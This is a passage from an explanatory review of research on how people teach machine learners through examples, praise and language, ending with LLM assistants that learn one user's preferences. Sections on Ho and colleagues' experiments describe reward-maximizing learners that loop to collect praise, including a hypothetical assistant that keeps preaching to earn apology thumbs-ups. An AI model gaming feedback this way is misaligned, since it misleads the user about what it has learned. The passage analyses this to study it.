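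Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, named this measure the teaching dimension. For a single rule, it is the smallest number of labeled examples that rules out every other candidate. For a set of rules, it is the largest number that any rule in the set requires. "Accept everything" requires only one example, because if 30,000 is acceptable, so is every lower price. A cutoff of 19,000 requires two, and no cutoff requires more, so the teaching dimension of the set is 2.

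### Where people start

In *How Do Humans Teach*, Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011) asked 31 people to teach a humanoid robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Participants first arranged photos of objects along a ruler, from a building at one end to a toothbrush at the other, and labeled each one "graspable" or "not graspable". Then they held up photos for the robot one at a time, using as few as they thought necessary. The robot learned nothing and only followed movement with its gaze, so that everyone had the same experience.

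A perfect teacher would start with the two objects on either side of the cutoff. Nobody did. Twenty people started with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable and five with something else. The average sequence had about eight photos, and Khan and colleagues sorted the sequences into three strategies:

- Fourteen people (45%) started at the two extremes and worked inwards.
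- Fourteen (45%) moved along the scale from one end towards the other.
- Three (10%) showed only graspable objects. All three were in the group that could talk freely to the robot, and they explained why each object was graspable, so they may have felt that they had already given it the rule.

Most participants said afterwards that they had wanted to start with clear examples. Khan and colleagues argue that this makes sense if the learner doesn't know which feature matters. Besides being graspable or not, a squirrel is brown, furry and shy. In their model, the learner picks at random from all the cutoffs, on any feature, that fit the examples so far. Two borderline objects hardly differ in graspability but may differ a lot in color, so the learner will probably settle on the wrong feature. With two extreme objects, the learner is more likely to choose graspability, but its cutoff will be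 less precise.

Suppose graspability runs from 0 to 1 and the cutoff is at 1/2. The best first pair of examples then lies at $a$ and $1-a$, where

$$a = \frac{\sqrt{c^2 + 2c} - c + 1}{2}$$

and $c$ is the total difference between the two objects on all the irrelevant features. Two random objects differ by 1/3 on each feature on average, so nine irrelevant features give $c = 3$ and $a = 0.94$, close to the extreme. With each new pair of examples, fewer irrelevant features still fit all the labels, so $c$ shrinks and the best examples move inwards. With nine irrelevant features and average values of $c$, the second pair belongs at about 0.82 and 0.18, and the fourth at 0.61 and 0.39.

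With no irrelevant features, $c$ is 0 and the best starting point under the formula is the boundary. Zhu reports a follow-up that tested this with lines that differed in only one feature. Of 32 people, 56% started at the boundary and 19% used the extremes. This fits the explanation, although the two experiments also differed in their materials and participants, which could have contributed to the result. Starting with clear cases is therefore a sensible way to show a learner which feature matters, as long as the teacher doesn't stop there.

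People can also find the boundary when examples have many features. Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, gave 39 people plain descriptions of four text patterns, such as "exactly five digits", and asked them to write examples that would help a friend learn each one. Many of the negative examples were near misses. For instance, a participant might write "12345" as a match and then "1234" as a non-match. Examples within a set were far more similar than expected by chance, because participants often made a negative example by lightly editing a positive one. Participants mislabeled 6.6% of their examples.

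These teachers may have chosen examples near the boundary because, unlike the teachers in the graspability task, they had an exact rule in words and could write any example they liked. A photo of a toothbrush can't be edited to make the toothbrush slightly less graspable. Colin produces the same kind of close pair when he deletes one preachy sentence from a draft, but he doesn't have an exact rule.

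### What people leave out

Rules with several conditions need more examples, and people are worse at choosing those examples. In *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2010), 24 people taught a robot called Simon to recognize a "house" made of two paper shapes. A house has to meet three conditions: the top piece is pink, the top piece is a triangle, and the bottom piece is a square. The color of the bottom piece and the sizes of both pieces don't matter.

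After Simon has seen one house, each of the six features might or might not matter, which leaves $2^6 = 64$ possible rules. A perfect teacher then shows him a second house with all three irrelevant features changed. This shows that none of the three matters and leaves 8 rules. Next, the teacher shows three shapes that are not houses, each with one relevant feature changed. Each shape halves the number of rules, to 4, 2 and then 1. The lesson takes five examples. In general, if $r$ of $n$ features matter, the teaching dimension is the smaller of $r + 2$ and $n + 1$.

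Of the 24 participants, 22 began well by showing a house first. But only two showed a house that changed all three irrelevant features at once. Only about a third of the negative examples were as informative as they could have been. The others changed too many features together or gave Simon no new information. Eighteen people stopped before they had ruled out every rival rule, and ten of them stopped while Simon still couldn't classify every shape correctly. The six who ruled out every rival rule needed about 11 examples on average.

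In a later paper, *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners* (2014), Cakmak and Thomaz note that the examples these teachers chose, though poor for this learner, might be ideal for another. For instance, changing one feature at a time makes a lesson easier for a human pupil to follow.

### Repetition and easy tests

In *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching* (2020), Hong, Lee and colleagues studied a more realistic task. They asked 100 people to train an image recognizer with their phones, using 30 photos of each of three similar products, such as three jars of spice. The recognizer had to work "anywhere, anytime, for anyone", and participants believed good training would earn them a bonus.

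Nearly everyone relied on clear, typical views. The logo or label appeared in the photos of 98 participants, and in about 85% of the average participant's photos. Most people varied at least one of distance, angle, background or lighting, but 23 varied none of them and only 11 varied all four. Five of the 23 said they were aiming for consistency, including one who described the goal as "Keeping the pictures the same." Consistency helps in labeling, where the same object should always get the same name, but these participants applied it to the examples themselves.

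Participants varied their test photos even less than their training photos. They took 15 test photos after training the recognizer, and 30 people included no variety in them. When Hong and colleagues then offered a bonus for a better second attempt, average performance on the participants' own test photos stayed at 0.75, where 1 is perfect. The 22 people who said they would change nothing had an average score of 0.98, so their easy tests had given them little reason to change.

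Some participants also assumed that the recognizer could read the labels, which it couldn't. Current assistants can read labels in photos, so that assumption would now be correct. Users may overestimate or underestimate what a learner can do, and their ideas can go out of date when the model changes.

### Instructions, motivation and practice

Asking people to teach efficiently doesn't seem to be enough to make them do it. In a second experiment in their 2010 paper, Cakmak and Thomaz had 20 people teach a simulated Simon two concepts. Before the second concept, they asked half the participants to use as few examples and questions as possible. This group's mix of good and bad examples hardly changed, and only two of the ten ruled out every rival rule.

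The other ten were given the perfect teacher's strategy as a set of steps, an approach Cakmak and Thomaz later called teaching guidance. Over the first five examples, Simon's average accuracy score was 0.72 in this group and 0.52 in the group that had only been asked to be efficient. A perfect teacher would have reached 0.82. But only one of the ten finished in five examples, and most had trouble with the negative examples. A typical mistake was to change the right feature, say the color, and then show the same object in another wrong color instead of moving on to its shape.

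The 2014 paper by Cakmak and Thomaz tested guidance on more people. In its first experiment, 160 people taught a program to recognize types of cartoon face, such as an angry one with raised outer brows and a downturned mouth. Half the participants got step-by-step instructions.

| Result | No guidance | Step-by-step guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Ruled out every rival rule | 17 of 80 | 41 of 80 |
| Taught as efficiently as possible | 1 of 80 | 17 of 80 |
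| Faces classified correctly after the ideal number of examples | 39% | 82% |

The program answered "Not sure" unless every remaining rule agreed, so it declined to classify the other 61% and 18% of faces rather than misclassifying them. The guidance clearly worked, but nearly half of the guided teachers still fell short. Many did not notice, since 57 of the 80 said they had no problems with the instructions but only 17 followed them perfectly. Everyone who reported difficulty following the steps mentioned the negative examples, where part of the problem was losing track of which features they had already changed.

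Cakmak and Thomaz also gave some people looser advice, which was to vary their positive examples and make the negative ones almost positive. This improved the teaching of faces, though less than the steps did. It also helped people who taught a program to recognize a mouse gesture. When people taught a program to recognize polar bears, the advice led to better results after five examples, but the advantage had disappeared by the end. Some people chose a panda as a near miss, but the program compared only the colors in the pictures, so it did not treat the examples that looked borderline to people as borderline.

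Practice can help people teach a program if they see what it has learned. In *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching*, Göpfert, Kuhl and colleagues (2021) had 800 people teach a program the colored regions of 12 maps, with eight clicks per map. After each click, the program drew the borders it had inferred. Overall, people did better than random clicking, and they improved with practice when the program labeled each spot by its nearest click. They did not clearly improve with a decision tree, which uses a chain of if-then rules. Showing people their earlier clicks on the map helped with both programs.

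Colin is worse off than these map teachers. A memory page may show him what the assistant has stored, much like the marked clicks, but nothing shows him the border the assistant has inferred between a warning and a sermon.

### Learners that reveal their doubts

If people are good at choosing positive examples and poor at choosing negative ones, they could provide the positive ones and let the learner ask about the rest, as Cakmak and Thomaz recommend. Suh and colleagues proved that a similar arrangement, in which the teacher chooses some examples and the learner chooses others, has an advantage over leaving the choice to either alone. They also found that showing people ideal sets of examples improved training further.

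In the car price example, the teacher's choices greatly affect how many questions the learner needs to ask. If the teacher starts with two clear cases, such as 12,000 and 28,000, then 16,000 cutoffs remain and the learner may still need 14 questions, only one fewer than the original 15. Starting with 18,500 and 19,500 leaves 1,000 cutoffs, and 10 questions are enough.

A learner can also report its remaining uncertainty to help the teacher pick better examples. *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) tested this with a card-sorting task. The cards vary in color, fill, number and shape, with three possibilities for each. A rule uses one of these features to sort cards into two bins. For example, red cards go in bin 1, blue cards in bin 2 and green cards in either. There are 24 such rules. The teacher places one card at a time, the learner comments after each, and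 the teacher ends the session once the learner seems to have learned the rule.

Two known biases could make people teach this badly. The representativeness heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles what one has in mind. Red and blue cards resemble the rule, so a teacher may keep placing them and forget the green ones. But under one rival rule, green goes in bin 1, blue goes in bin 2 and red can go in either. Correctly placed red and blue cards always fit that rule too, so they can't rule it out, but a single green card in bin 2 does. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for whatever fits one's existing beliefs, and it affects how the teacher interprets the learner's comments. A teacher with the color rule in mind expects to hear about red and blue, and may miss why a comment about diamonds matters.

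Callaghan and colleagues built both biases into the learner's model of its teacher. They did not measure the biases separately in people, so the experiment shows that a learner designed around them can help, but not how common they are. The learner estimated what the teacher thought the learner knew. When the teacher's belief seemed wrong, the learner named the feature the teacher appeared to be teaching as the basis of the rule, such as shape, and another it couldn't yet rule out, such as fill.

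Thirty-five people took part in person, and the analysis covers 30 of them. Each taught this learner and two simpler ones. The simpler learners also reported their uncertainty, but without relating it to what the teacher seemed to believe. One gave extra comments when the full model would have, and the other gave them at random times.

After the two-part comments, people chose more informative cards for the new learner than for either of the others. After ordinary one-part comments, the new learner did better than the learner with random timing, but not significantly better than the one with matched timing. Both the content and timing of the comments therefore seem to matter.

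The practical benefits were less certain. Teachers made somewhat fewer attempts to end the session too early, but the overall difference was marginally significant (p < 0.10; researchers usually require p < 0.05). Sessions did not take significantly less time. Teachers rated the new learner's comments as more useful (3.6 versus 3.1 for the others), but they were no more confident that they understood what it knew, and many couldn't tell the learners apart. Teachers can evidently improve without noticing, so a user's sense of having taught well may be a poor guide to the result.

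### The biases, and what they would do to candor

Colin could make each of these mistakes while teaching an assistant to be candid about health risks without preaching.

| Tendency | Evidence | Colin's version |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping to clear cases | 26 of 31 people started at or near an extreme (Khan and colleagues) | He rates only the worst sermons and the best answers |
| Too little variety | 23 of 100 people varied nothing (Hong and colleagues) | He corrects only replies about blood pressure |
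| Weak negative examples | About a third were fully informative (Cakmak and Thomaz) | He rejects a reply that is long, preachy and wrong |
| Leaving rival rules standing | A model built around this drew better examples, but nobody measured the bias itself (Callaghan and colleagues) | He never shows that a long, frank reply is fine |
| Stopping early | 18 of 24 people left rival rules standing (Cakmak and Thomaz) | He stops correcting after one good reply |
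| Testing on easy cases | 30 of 100 people tested with no variety (Hong and colleagues) | He asks about ibuprofen again and is satisfied |
| Expecting the learner to think like a person | Some people chose a panda as a near miss for a program that compared only colors (Cakmak and Thomaz) | He assumes it knows that his brother's smoking is the same issue |

The first tendency is well supported, but the near misses in Ouyang and Frank's experiment show that it isn't universal. When users teach a value, its main effect is that they leave out the difficult cases. Colin's feedback shows that he welcomes the ibuprofen warning but not the lecture on his duty to look after himself. It doesn't show whether the model should tell him that "most people in your position would cut down on wine", which is both information and a nudge.

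The same gap affects how likely a risk has to be before he wants to hear about it. Suppose he has welcomed a warning about a side effect that affects 1 in 10 people and rejected one about a side effect that affects 1 in a million. His feedback fits any cutoff in that 100,000-fold range, so the assistant has to guess whether to warn him if a new medicine has a side effect that affects 1 in 1,000. If he accepted a warning about a 1 in 2,000 risk and rejected one about a 1 in 5,000 risk, the range would be far narrower. He is unlikely to think of such a pair himself, but the assistant could propose it. It could also show him the same reply about wine with and without the sentence about most people.

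### When the teacher doesn't know the boundary

In most of these experiments, the researchers gave participants the rule. Khan and colleagues let people decide what was graspable, but their analysis still had to allow for a mix of "graspable" and "not graspable" labels near the cutoff. If people can be unsure whether they could pick up an object, Colin may well be unsure where frankness turns into preaching. He might not discover his view until he sees a borderline reply, and he might give a different answer the next day.

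Teaching dimension has no clear meaning in that case, because it counts the examples that single out one correct rule. A learner that asks about cases near the boundary also has a problem, because the answers are least reliable there. Suppose the learner's first question is about a price of 20,000, and the car buyer, whose true limit is 19,000, is tempted and says yes. A learner that trusts every answer will rule out all lower cutoffs and end up at 20,000, even if all the later answers are correct. A learner that allows for mistakes can recover, but it needs more questions. Clear cases have an advantage here because the teacher is most likely to be right about them.

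None of these experiments used a language model as the learner. A current assistant already has a general idea of what preaching is, so a few clear examples may be enough to show it what Colin means. The failure rates for paper houses and cartoon faces therefore don't apply directly. But the assistant can't infer from general knowledge which borderline cases Colin would count as preaching, and people in several of these experiments tended not to give borderline examples.

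## Experiments on how people teach with praise, criticism and language

Colin usually teaches his assistant by reacting to what it writes with a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a remark, rather than by choosing examples for it. What the assistant learns from these reactions depends on how it interprets praise.

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) compared two ways people might expect a reward to teach. A parent who gives a child a sticker for using the toilet may expect the child to treat it as a reward and do whatever brings the most stickers. Or the parent may expect the child to take the sticker as a message that using the toilet was right. In both cases the child uses the toilet again, so a single action can't show which one the parent had in mind.

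Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, gave both readings a mathematical form. A reward-maximizer values an action $a_t$ in a situation $s_t$ by adding up the feedback, $f$, that it can collect from then on:

$$Q(s_t, a_t) = f_t + \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\gamma f_{t+1} + \gamma^2 f_{t+2} + \dots\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A learner that reads feedback as a message tries to work out the policy $\pi^*$ that the teacher wants, given the history $h_t$ of actions and feedback so far:

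$$P(\pi^* \mid h_t) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

Ten thumbs-ups for one action make this learner surer that the action is right, but they don't make it want an eleventh.

### A learner that never reaches the door

Suppose a dog stands four steps from a door, and its owner wants it to go in. She gives +1 for each step towards the door and 0 for each step back. If the dog walks straight to the door, it earns 4 points and the lesson ends. If it steps forward and back for 20 moves, it earns 10 points and can keep earning more. A dog that maximizes its reward and cares enough about later points will therefore never go in. If the lesson were limited to 20 moves, the dog could earn the most, 12 points, by walking three steps, pacing for 16 moves and entering on the last one.

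Discounting future points prevents this loop only if the learner is very shortsighted. Suppose each point loses 10% of its value for every move it is delayed, so the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. When the learner is one step from the door, going in earns 1 point, while turning back and pacing forever earns 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …, or about 4.7. Turning back earns more whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.62. According to Ho and colleagues (2019), making learners shortsighted does prevent such loops, but it also prevents useful generalization to later actions.

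The owner could prevent the loop by giving −1 for each step back, or by rewarding only the arrival. If people think of praise as a reward, they should do something like this once they notice the problem.

### What people did with virtual dogs

The experiments used a grid of nine tiles. A dog starts in the bottom left corner and should follow a path two tiles up and then two tiles right to a house in the top right corner. The other four tiles are a garden, which it should avoid. After each move, the participant gives feedback on a scale from −1 (a mild shock) to +1 (treats), with scolding, nothing and praise in between.

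A dog can leave the path, cross the garden and return to the start in six moves. A teacher who praises right moves and scolds wrong ones will praise four of these moves and scold two. If each praise adds half a point and each scolding subtracts half a point, the dog gains 1 point per lap.

| Experiments in the 2019 paper | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 24 different dogs make one move each | 39 | 36 gave feedback with at least one profitable loop |
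| The same, with only physical feedback or only spoken feedback | 80 | 36 of 40 and 35 of 40 did so |
| One dog improves, has two perfect days, then walks the loop | 37 | The loop earned +0.67 on average |
| One dog improves, has seven perfect days, then walks the loop | 41 | The loop earned +0.19, not clearly more than zero |
| The learner really learns from the feedback (three experiments) | 540 | People taught message-readers well but often failed with reward-maximizers |

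In the first experiment, 35 of the 39 people said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. They gave the feedback even though they didn't expect the scoldings to hurt the dog more than the praise pleased it.

In the first experiment, about two-fifths of the participants praised any step onto the path, even steps away from the house, which neither hypothesis had predicted. Most of them had mentioned the house when they described the goal, so they hadn't simply misunderstood the task. They may have been teaching "stay on the path" before teaching the rest of the task. Colin might do the same by giving a thumbs-up to any reply that doesn't preach, even one that leaves out the warning he needs.

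The last three experiments tested the effects of a real mismatch. Each had 180 people, who each taught one of six programs over ten "days" of up to ten moves. Four of the programs maximized reward and two treated feedback as a message. In two of the experiments the learner appeared as a dog, and in the third as a four-year-old boy who had to keep his muddy feet off a white carpet. Earlier simulations had shown that all six programs could learn the dog's task from a teacher who used the right incentives.

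Participants taught every kind of program to stay on the path. They often taught the reward-maximizers nothing more, because these programs walked up and down the path collecting praise. Stronger reward-maximizers, such as those that planned ahead, tended to be harder to teach. Participants didn't respond by praising less, and in two of the experiments they praised some reward-maximizers more. Ho and colleagues conclude that people have a strong bias towards using feedback as communication, even when it visibly isn't working.

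The evidence for that is good, though it covers only one small map and a teacher with no other aims. It also leaves some room for the other hypothesis. In the fourth experiment, praise for each correct step fell steadily, and after a week of perfect behavior the six-move loop no longer clearly earned a net reward. But praise for individual steps never fell to zero, so shorter loops could still have earned one.

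People seem to treat punishment as a message too. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment that conveys the message to work as well as a harmful one.

When Colin rates a single reply in isolation, the two readings agree, because the assistant can't repeat a cycle of actions to collect more praise. Over a conversation, they can differ. Suppose he gives a thumbs-up whenever the assistant apologizes and rewrites an answer without the preaching, but doesn't rate answers that were fine the first time. A reward-maximizer should then keep preaching, because each apology and rewrite earns another thumbs-up.

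### More praise than criticism, and praise in advance

Praise doesn't always refer to what the learner has just done. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), 18 people tried to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake, and 17 succeeded. The participants could send Sophie a positive or negative message at any time by dragging the mouse, and could attach it to an object by clicking that object. The instructions described these messages as feedback.

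On average, 69.8% of a person's messages were positive. Sophie's improvement can't fully explain this, since most people already gave more praise than criticism in the first quarter of training, when she was still making mistakes. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to encourage her, or may have stopped criticizing her because she didn't visibly react to it. But in Ho's experiment with 24 dogs, where people graded every possible move, they gave almost equal amounts of praise and punishment.

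If Colin is generous in the same way, his thumbs-down is more informative than his thumbs-up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that he rates every reply and gives a thumbs-up to 95% of those he likes and 50% of those that moralize a little. A thumbs-up then multiplies the odds that he liked the reply by 1.9, while a thumbs-down divides them by 10. A learner that treats the two clicks as equally strong evidence will overestimate how much he likes moralizing replies.

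Fifteen of the 18 people also rewarded the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf. Sophie hadn't done anything with it yet, so the reward could only mean "use this next". Her learning program couldn't interpret it that way and credited the reward to what she had just done. The same thing could happen in a chat if Colin gives a thumbs-up to a reply that ends with "I'll leave out the advice next time." He may be approving the promise, while the learner records approval of the advice that came before it.

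*Sophie's Kitchen*, the MIT Media Lab's summary of the project, reports that an agent designed around these habits learned faster. It also recommends that an agent show what it will do next, for example by looking at the object it is about to pick up, so that people can target their guidance better. The summary lists a longer 2008 article by Thomaz and Breazeal.

### Praise depends on how the learner usually behaves

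People can praise an action at one time and criticize the same action at another. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green tiles. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green tiles, an "alright" dog took a long detour around them, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. Each participant saw one of these behaviors twice. In the third round, every dog took the "alright" route, and the researchers compared the feedback participants gave for its first step.

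| What the dog had done before | Average feedback for the same step (−50 to 50) |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People praised the step when it was an improvement and criticized it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues describe this kind of feedback with the advantage function, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

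$Q^{\pi}$ is the expected outcome if the learner takes this action and then behaves as usual, and $V^{\pi}$ is the expected outcome if it behaves as usual from the start. The advantage, $Q^{\pi} - V^{\pi}$, is positive when the action is better than the learner's usual behavior and negative when it is worse. As a good action becomes a habit, its advantage shrinks to zero.

The formula fits the first row of the table better than the second. A dog that repeats its usual "alright" walk is no better or worse than before, so it should get about 0. But it got the lowest average of the three, although the difference from the "good" group wasn't statistically significant. People may also have been punishing a lack of progress.

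MacGlashan and colleagues built a learner called COACH around this idea. It doesn't add up future feedback. After each signal $f$, it adjusts the numbers $\theta$ that control its behavior:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha f\, \frac{\nabla_{\theta}\, \pi(s, a)}{\pi(s, a)}$$

The fraction points in the direction that makes the action just taken more likely, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. Praise makes the action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and feedback of 0 changes nothing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) used the same rule with only three signals, −1, 0 and 1, which is close to what thumbs buttons provide.

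With this rule, the dog reaches the door even if its owner doesn't change her feedback. Each +1 makes the dog more likely to step forward from that tile, and each 0 changes nothing, so the dog gradually stops stepping back.

The loop also disappears from the feedback itself if the owner grades each move relative to what the dog usually does. An owner who wants the dog to reach the door in as few moves as possible might subtract 1 point for each move. One dog might wander at random, while another already walks straight to the door. At the starting tile, a wall means that either dog can only move forward.

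| Steps from the door | Wandering dog: forward | Wandering dog: back | Trained dog: forward | Trained dog: back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 3 | +2 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | +4 | −4 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | +6 | −6 | 0 | −2 |

From two steps away, the wandering dog needs 12 more moves on average. From one step away it needs 7, so stepping forward brings the total to 8, counting the step. That is 4 fewer than its average, so the dog gets +4. If it then turns back, it gets −6. Every round trip loses 2 points, for either dog and on any pair of tiles, because going back cancels the gain from getting closer and the dog has still used two moves. The wandering dog would earn 12 points by walking straight in, so even a reward-maximizer would now choose the door.

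*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of COACH converges when feedback follows the advantage function exactly. Real people can only estimate a learner's habits from what they see, though they may do so fairly well. In the third experiment in Ho's 2019 paper, people's ratings of the dog's ability correlated with its true ability at 0.95 on average.

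Learners that treat praise as an absolute score have trouble learning from such teachers. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this on a small wheeled robot with TAMER, an earlier program that estimates how much reward each action deserves. They gave the robot a burst of rewards for staying still near a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded that once, and the robot drove off, because the single reward was weaker than the earlier burst and so lowered its estimate for staying. COACH avoids this problem because any reward strengthens the behavior. With COACH, the robot learned five behaviors in under two minutes each, but the trainer was a co-author of the paper, so this result doesn't show that beginners could do the same.

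### What people say when they can use words

People can't use a click to show which part of a behavior was good, but they often specify it when they can type. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) paired 208 people into 104 teams for a ten-round game. In each round, the learner had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect colored shapes worth between −10 and 10 points each. Only the teacher could see what each shape was worth. After each round, the teacher could send chat messages, and both players' bonuses depended on the learner's score.

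The messages took three forms, and some rounds contained more than one:

- Evaluative feedback, such as "Not a good move", appeared in 63% of rounds.
- Descriptive feedback, such as "I think Yellow is bad", appeared in 34%.
- Imperative feedback, such as "Top left would have been better", appeared in 6%.

Teachers tended to begin with description and move to evaluation as the learners' scores rose. When the scores dropped in the sixth round, teachers returned to description. This makes sense if people explain until the learner understands and then only confirm that it is on track. Imperatives may have been rare because the best set of objects is hard to spell out in a message, and the next round had different objects.

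Sumers and colleagues also show why the form matters to a learner. Their model gives each message a sentiment score, $\zeta$, and assumes that it roughly equals the total value of whatever the message is about:

$$\zeta \approx f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots$$

Each $w$ is the value the teacher puts on one kind of object, and each $f$ is how much of that kind the message refers to. Suppose the robot has collected two pink squares and a yellow circle, and "Good job" scores +10. The squares could be worth 5 each and the circle 0, or the squares 8 each and the circle −6. "Pink squares are good" refers only to the squares, so the learner can assign all the credit to them. Similarly, Colin's "good answer" applies to the warning, length and tone of a reply together, while "I liked that you told me the risk" applies only to the warning.

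The researchers paired new human teachers with three programs, all of which learned from the teachers' messages. The pedagogic program did nearly as well as human learners, who, unlike the programs, could see their scores. In Milli and Dragan's test with real teachers, pedagogic learning had no clear benefit, possibly because a choice of route is easier to misread than words are.

### Instructions for now, descriptions for later

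Whether an instruction or a description teaches more depends on how long the learner will have to manage alone. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, worked this out for a mushroom picker who gets one piece of advice. An instruction names one of nine mushrooms to pick. A description gives the value of one feature, for instance that blue mushrooms are worth −2. The value of a piece of advice is

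$$U = \frac{1}{H}\, U_{\text{present}} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{H}\right) U_{\text{future}}$$

where $H$ is the number of choices the picker will make with it, the first of them in the patch the adviser can see. Each patch holds three of the nine mushrooms, so the named one turns up in only a third of future patches. In the others, a picker who takes the instruction literally has to choose at random.

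In simulations, instructions were best when $H$ was 1 and descriptions were best over longer periods. In a behavioral experiment, the model predicted what human advisers said. A pedagogic learner also recovered the advisers' preferences. The learner can go wrong if it misjudges whether the adviser is thinking of this patch or of all the later ones. Sumers and colleagues found that inferring the time span along with the preferences reduces that risk.

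Colin faces the same choice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the instruction "cut the last paragraph" is worth 2 for the current draft and 0.5 for each later one, since some later drafts will end with something useful. The description "I don't want to be told how to live" is worth 1 for every draft. The instruction is worth more in total over one or two drafts, the two are equal over three, and the description is worth more over four or more. An assistant with a memory also has to distinguish between them, because if it saves "cut the last paragraph" as a permanent preference, it will eventually delete a useful ending such as a warning.

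### Reading a thumbs-up, and fewer of them

As in the experiments on choosing examples, none of these learners was a general-purpose language model, so any conclusion about assistants is an inference.

When Colin gives a reply a thumbs-up, he is probably commenting on that reply, and often comparing it with what he has come to expect. The reply may still fall short of his standard. After a month of preachy answers, he may approve of one with a single preachy sentence. If the assistant saves that answer as a model of what he wants, it won't learn to leave that sentence out.

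His changing expectations also make ratings from different months hard to compare. Suppose he gave a thumbs-up to 80% of replies with one preachy sentence in January, but to only 20% of replies without any in April, because he now takes candor for granted. A learner that treats ratings as absolute scores will score January's replies higher and start adding preachy sentences again. Asking him to choose between the two kinds of reply side by side would avoid this, since his current expectations would apply to both. Pooling ratings from many users raises the same problem, because a newcomer may praise a reply that disappoints a long-time user who has come to expect more.

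If Colin praises the assistant less often, it can mean that the assistant has improved or that he has given up. Silence can also mean that he has given up, and people seldom give assistants feedback anyway. Praise doesn't always fall as a learner improves. Sophie's teachers sent more messages per action over the first three quarters of training, apparently because they saw that the messages were working.

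His reaction to the next sermon would help show whether he is content or has given up. If he has gone quiet because the assistant is doing well, he should respond to the sermon with a thumbs-down or, as in the sixth round of the shapes game, an explanation. The assistant doesn't need to preach on purpose to find out, because it will do so by mistake sooner or later.

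## Tests with simulated users: learning one person's preferences over time

The learners in the earlier experiments were mostly small programs, and few had to keep track of one person for long. Since 2025, researchers have built language-model assistants that do this. They test them mainly on simulated users, which are language models told to play someone with given preferences. Simulated users cost little to run and don't get tired, and researchers know their exact preferences, so they can check what the assistant has learned.

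### Text memory: ask, act, revise

Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, describe an assistant called PAHF that keeps short notes on each user. It handles a request in three steps:

1. It searches its notes. If they don't settle what the user wants, it asks one question and saves the answer.
2. It acts on the request, the notes and the answer.
3. If the user corrects the result, it revises the notes.

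In one example, a user called Kate wants a drink on three different days. On the first day the assistant has no notes, so it asks and learns that she likes Coke. On the second day she is sleepy. The assistant finds its note and brings Coke, and she tells it that she prefers tea when she is sleepy. On the third day it brings tea, but by then she prefers coffee, so she has to correct it again. The assistant doesn't ask on the second and third days because it already has a note that seems to answer the question.

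When Kate corrects the assistant, a language model decides whether her message contains anything personal and, if so, condenses it into a note. If a similar note exists, the model merges the two; otherwise it adds the new one. If Kate wants tea when she is sleepy, a merged note has to keep that condition, or the assistant will bring her tea at lunch.

Liang and colleagues tested PAHF on two kinds of task. In one, 40 simulated users asked a household robot to fetch things or put them away. In the other, 20 simulated users went shopping, and the assistant had to choose one of three products or buy nothing. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, ran the assistant and played the users, but a fixed set of rules judged the purchases. The assistant first practiced with feedback, and the researchers then tested it without any. Next, they gave every user new preferences, which in the household task were the opposite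 of the old ones, and repeated both stages.

| Version | Household, first preferences | Household, new preferences | Shopping, first preferences | Shopping, new preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

Most of the improvement came from corrections. In the household task, once preferences had changed, the version that could only ask questions did worse than the version with no memory. It had stopped asking because it already had notes, but those notes were now wrong. Adding questions to corrections raised the test scores by only 0.5 to 3.4 points, but it also reduced mistakes during practice. PAHF's household scores rose to 82.3% and 78.8% with the newer GPT-4.1 as the assistant, so the exact percentages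 will soon be out of date.

The paper also gives a bound on mistakes. Suppose there are $T$ tasks, the user's preferences change $K$ times, and a share $\gamma$ of the tasks is ambiguous. The assistant asks $k$ questions about each ambiguous task, and each question has $m$ possible answers that narrow things down equally well. The expected number of mistakes is then at most about

$$K + \gamma T m^{-k}$$

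If 20 of 100 tasks are ambiguous, the user changes their mind twice, and the AI asks one four-way question per ambiguous task, the total is 2 + 20/4 = 7 mistakes.

The proof assumes that users answer truthfully and that their corrections reveal the right action. The simulated users were just as cooperative. When one user's favorite drink changed, it explained that it used to prefer herbal tea and now preferred coffee. A real person might just say "coffee, please", which could mean a lasting change or only what they want today.

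### Weight updates: learning from the next message

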